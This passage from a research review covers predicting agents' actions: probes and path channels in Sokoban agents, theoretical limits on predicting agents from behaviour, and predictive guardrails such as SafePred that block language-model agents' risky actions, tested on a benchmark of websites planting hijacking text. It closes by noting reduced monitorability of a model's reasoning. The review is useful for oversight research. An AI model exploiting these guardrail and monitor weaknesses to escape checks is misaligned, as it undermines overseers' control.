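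They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level, which makes its next few moves harder to forecast. Forcing it to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the circles in the first five steps, which suggests that it circles to gain computing time. A probe for whether the agent was currently circling reached an F1 score of only 31%, so even a perfect map of the box routes might not predict some of the agent's early moves.

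In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Aaron David Tucker, Adam Gleave and Garriga-Alonso looked for the plan without probes, by inspecting all 96 channels of the network's hidden state. They found that 59 directly represent future movement. For instance, a "right" channel is active on squares from which a box will move right. When the researchers erased the information these path channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

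The weights between channels show how the network builds a route. If a target lies a few squares to the right of a box, the network first activates the "right" channel near both. One kernel (a small grid of weights) extends this activation rightward from the box, and another extends it leftward from the target, until the two meet. Weaker kernels add turns. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels spread back along a blocked route, erasing it so that another can form. If two directions are active on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

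This supports the comparison with bidirectional search much more firmly than the decoded pictures did, and the researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other trained networks. The kernels also encode where a push moves a box, so a network built without a world model learned part of one. In October 2026, Du and Chung reported in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that AI agents investigating a trained DRC agent without access to Bush and colleagues' results recovered most of the probing findings but missed the bidirectional search.

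The path channels also contain some information about timing. Short-term channels predict movements up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second crossing until the first is over. A forecaster predicting the next five moves could focus on the short-term channels. Chung and colleagues' predictor received all of DRC's hidden states, but would have had to learn any such division itself.

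*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also criticizes the earlier probes for finding a "predictive, not causal representation", because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This criticism is convincing for the agent's own movements, where changing the path channels redirected the agent 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when using the probe. It is less convincing for boxes, where the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. Correlated channels are also less of a problem for forecasting an agent's actions than for steering them.

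### What remains untested for IMPALA

None of these studies examined the IMPALA agent from the forecasting experiments. The closest evidence is a preliminary test by Bush and colleagues on a different feed-forward network, a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, which they trained with the IMPALA algorithm for 250 million transitions. The network has no memory and no repeated ticks, but the probes could still read both labels from it. Box directions became easier to read up to about the tenth block and agent directions up to about the sixteenth, after which both became harder to read. Interventions worked very well at the first block. A network may therefore be able to develop a plan as information passes through its layers, without recurrence.

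The ResNet result casts some doubt on calling IMPALA "non-planning", but it may not carry over, because the ResNet had ten times as much training and a different architecture. Chung and colleagues may also have missed signs of a plan, since they mainly used IMPALA's last convolutional layer, and in the ResNet the plan was easier to read in earlier layers. Running the two square-level probes on every layer of their IMPALA agent, and then intervening on any representations found, would help show whether the agent forms a partial plan.

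## Using predictions for safety: theory and tests on language-model agents

Chung and colleagues suggest that an operator could use forecasts to interrupt a deployed agent before it does something unsafe. They describe this as a last resort alongside safe reinforcement learning. They have not tested it. In the Sokoban experiments they evaluated the forecasts but never stopped an agent, and they leave safety mechanisms based on action prediction to future work.

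Most of the safe reinforcement learning methods Chung, Niekum and Krueger discuss change what the agent learns or correct what it does. Some enforce limits during training. Others use a world model to find unsafe trajectories and lower their reward, or guide the agent back to a safe region when danger is near. Shielding, which Niekum helped develop, is closer to interruption because the shield blocks any action that would violate a designer's constraints.

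A shield can block a forbidden action when the agent picks it, so it does not need to forecast the agent's behaviour. For the self-driving car, it could block the command to enter a junction on red. But a fast-moving car has to start braking well before the junction, so the rule would also have to cover speed and distance. A forecast that the car will run the light would give someone time to brake without such a detailed rule, but the forecast may be wrong.

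Interruption based on forecasts has four requirements:

- **The agent's inner state or a good simulator.** The operator needs one of these at every step while the agent is running.
- **Data from the deployed policy.** Chung and colleagues think data from the agent's training might also work if the two environments are similar, but they did not try it.
- **A fixed policy.** If the agent keeps learning, the predictor's data describes an earlier version of it.
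- **An event defined in advance.** The predictor cannot warn about a harm that nobody thought of.

The data requirement is hardest to meet for the worst events, which are usually rare. If an event occurs in one window out of 100,000, a record of 50,000 transitions will probably not contain it. A simulator helps because the operator can look for the event in the rollout without training a predictor on past examples. Interruptions also make it harder to collect data, because once the operator stops the agent, nobody finds out whether the alarm was correct.

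### How many alarms would be real?

Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that was not going to do anything unsafe. The risk depends heavily on how common the event is. Consider an invented example in which an unsafe event occurs in 1% of windows. The predictor detects 90% of these events and raises a false alarm in 2% of the windows without one. The probability that an alarm is real is

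$$\Pr(\text{event}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.01\times 0.90}{0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.02}\approx 0.31$$

10,000 windows would produce 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If the event were ten times rarer, only about 4% of alarms would be correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the original 1% event rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

Whether 31% is good enough depends on what an interruption costs. Suppose that interrupting always prevents the event, that a needless interruption costs $C_f$ and that a missed event costs $C_m$. The operator should then interrupt whenever the probability of the event is above

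$$\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a missed event is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping the agent is a 1% probability of the event. The operator needs accurate probabilities to apply this rule, but the accuracy and F1 scores in the Sokoban study do not measure how accurate the predicted probabilities are.

### What behaviour alone can reveal

A forecast is also less useful if it fails when the environment changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new environment from watching it in an old one. They begin with assumptions that favour the observer:

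- The agent behaves as if it had a causal world model, in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model.
- It is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of every decision in the old environment.
- The observer knows these probabilities and can see the utility the agent receives.

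The observer cannot see the model, and many models may fit the same observations. To rule out a decision $d^*$, the observer must find an alternative $d$ with higher expected utility in the new environment under every model that fits. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

Their first theorem covers a new environment in which someone forces a variable $Z$ to take the value $z$. In the simplest case, the utility $Y$ is 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information about the situation. The observer can then rule out $d^*$ if and only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

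$$P_d(Z=z,\,Y=1)+P_{d^*}(Z=z,\,Y=0)>1$$

$P_d$ is the probability in the old environment when the agent chooses $d$. Neither term can exceed the probability that $Z=z$. Therefore, when the agent's decision does not affect $Z$, the observer can rule something out only if $Z$ already equaled $z$ more than half the time.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the old environment, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that brings everyone to this level. Patients who have this blood pressure naturally may differ in hidden ways from those who reach it with a drug, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice for the new patients. One world model that fits all the observations gives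 treatment 1 a success rate of 80% for these patients and treatment 0 a rate of 20%. Another that fits equally well gives treatment 1 a rate of 40% and treatment 0 a rate of 80%. The left side of the inequality is 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so the observer can rule out neither.

Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible models. But if the agent knows only that some part of the environment has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever it saw earlier. Some information about the new environment helps, but not always enough to rule out a decision. In the medical example, both treatments remain possible even if everyone knows that the share of patients with this blood pressure has risen to 90%. And if the agent is really pursuing a goal with no known relation to the utility the observer sees, its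 past behaviour gives no information about its choices in the new environment.

In the Sokoban study, the test levels were new but had the same rules and rewards as the training levels, so the results show only how well the methods predict behaviour within one kind of environment, which is the easier case. The settings with degraded world models did not test a change of environment either, because Chung and colleagues repeated the whole experiment in each setting. They could test such a change by training a predictor on ordinary Sokoban and then using it, without further training, on levels where some of the agent's moves fail.

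The theorems do not apply directly to the Sokoban agents. They concern single decisions by an agent that maximises expected utility, and they require data on every possible decision. Chung and colleagues recorded greedy agents, so their data do not include the outcomes of other choices.

Chung and colleagues' forecaster has the agent's policy as well as its past behaviour, and can run the policy in a simulator of the new environment without knowing what the agent believes. The difficulty is then building an accurate simulator. The agent's inner states could also help, since Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the observer's ignorance of the agent's internal mechanisms. If the medical AI had an explicit world model, as MuZero does, an observer could run it to see the results it predicts from both treatments for patients on the second drug. DRC has no such model, but a probe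 might still decode its plan on an unfamiliar board. Neither study tests these possibilities, and a probe or predictor trained in the old environment might misread the agent's inner state in the new one.

### Forecasting risks for computer-using agents

Researchers have begun to use predictions to control language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software or giving commands in a simulated world. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a guardrail, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In one example, an agent gets a project running by changing the computer's main version of Python. The change seems harmless at first but breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

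SafePred uses a second language model as its world model. Before each action, this model receives the current screen contents, the proposed action, the task, a list of safety policies and up to seven earlier steps. It describes in words the action's immediate effect and likely long-term consequences, without simulating the steps in between, and lists any policies the action would violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, SafePred blocks the action and gives the agent an explanation so that it can revise its action and plan.

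Chen and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and on WASP, a benchmark that tests whether text planted on websites can hijack the agent. HarmonyGuard, the strongest existing guardrail in the comparison, evaluates actions based only on the current situation.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, policy compliance | OS-Harm, task success | WASP, policy compliance | WASP, task success |
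|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These large gains are only weak evidence that SafePred's long-range forecasts work. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent complied with the policies in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also complied in all 44 when its instructions included a general safety warning, but then it completed only one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues list a 35% success rate for SafePred on the long-term tasks, which is also its rate for the whole benchmark. But their results for all 100 tasks and for the other 56 imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, or 25%, one more than without it. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from tasks with immediate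 risks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed harm.

The quality of the world model also mattered. On OS-Harm, the two strongest models Chen and colleagues tried as the predictor gave at least 98% compliance and 35% task success, while the other four gave 92% to 94% compliance and 19% to 24% task success. They found that open models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for a serious risk.

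On recorded WASP actions, SafePred was 90.6% accurate and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe actions. If the errors were independent, a task with 20 safe actions would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm does less harm than it would if it shut the agent down, because SafePred prompts the agent to try again. But SafePred's checks made tasks on OS-Harm take about three times as long.

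### When better forecasts do not make agents safer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined how such forecasts affect an agent's decisions. They compared agents with no predictor, agents that could choose to consult one, and agents whose actions had to pass a mandatory check. In the main comparison, the same language model acted as both agent and predictor. On HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office tasks, they scored safety adherence and task completion from 0 to 100:

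| Agent | Safety: no predictor | Safety: optional | Safety: mandatory | Completion: no predictor | Completion: optional | Completion: mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

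Mandatory checks made all four agents safer here, though two completed noticeably less of their tasks. The checks also used about 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Results were worse on IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, where the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

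Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor on IS-Bench, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 percentage points lower than when it had no predictor. The content of the forecasts cannot explain this drop, so changes of a few points on this benchmark are weak evidence that predictions help or hurt.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors on recorded tasks, asking whether the current action or a specific later one would be risky. Several models missed many more risks when predicting later actions than when judging the current one. Their overall accuracy sometimes hardly changed, because most actions are safe.

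Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use the content of the forecasts by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that safety gains do not depend on meaningful forecasts. This is convincing for the explanations, but the guardrail still had the predictor's original judgment of whether each action was risky and could use it to block actions. When they also reversed these judgments, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. The guardrail was probably blocking so many harmless actions that the agent had few chances to break a rule.

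In another test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual result of running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores were slightly lower than with ordinary forecasts. An agent that sees the correct result of one action can still commit a violation later in the task.

In one IS-Bench case, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and returned an instruction to switch off the strip, but the simulation did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's risk score was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

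These results partly match those from Sokoban, where simulations also became less useful when the world model was inaccurate. But the guardrails are given a proposed action and predict its consequences, whereas Chung and colleagues predict which actions the agent will choose next. A Sokoban agent's plan can reveal its next moves even if its model is wrong about their effects, but a guardrail needs a model that predicts those effects correctly.

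Zhao and colleagues' test on recorded tasks is closer to the Sokoban problem. To judge whether an action several steps ahead will be risky, the predictor has to anticipate both what the agent will do and how the environment will respond. A language model's written reasoning could serve as a readable plan, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that its new model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial.
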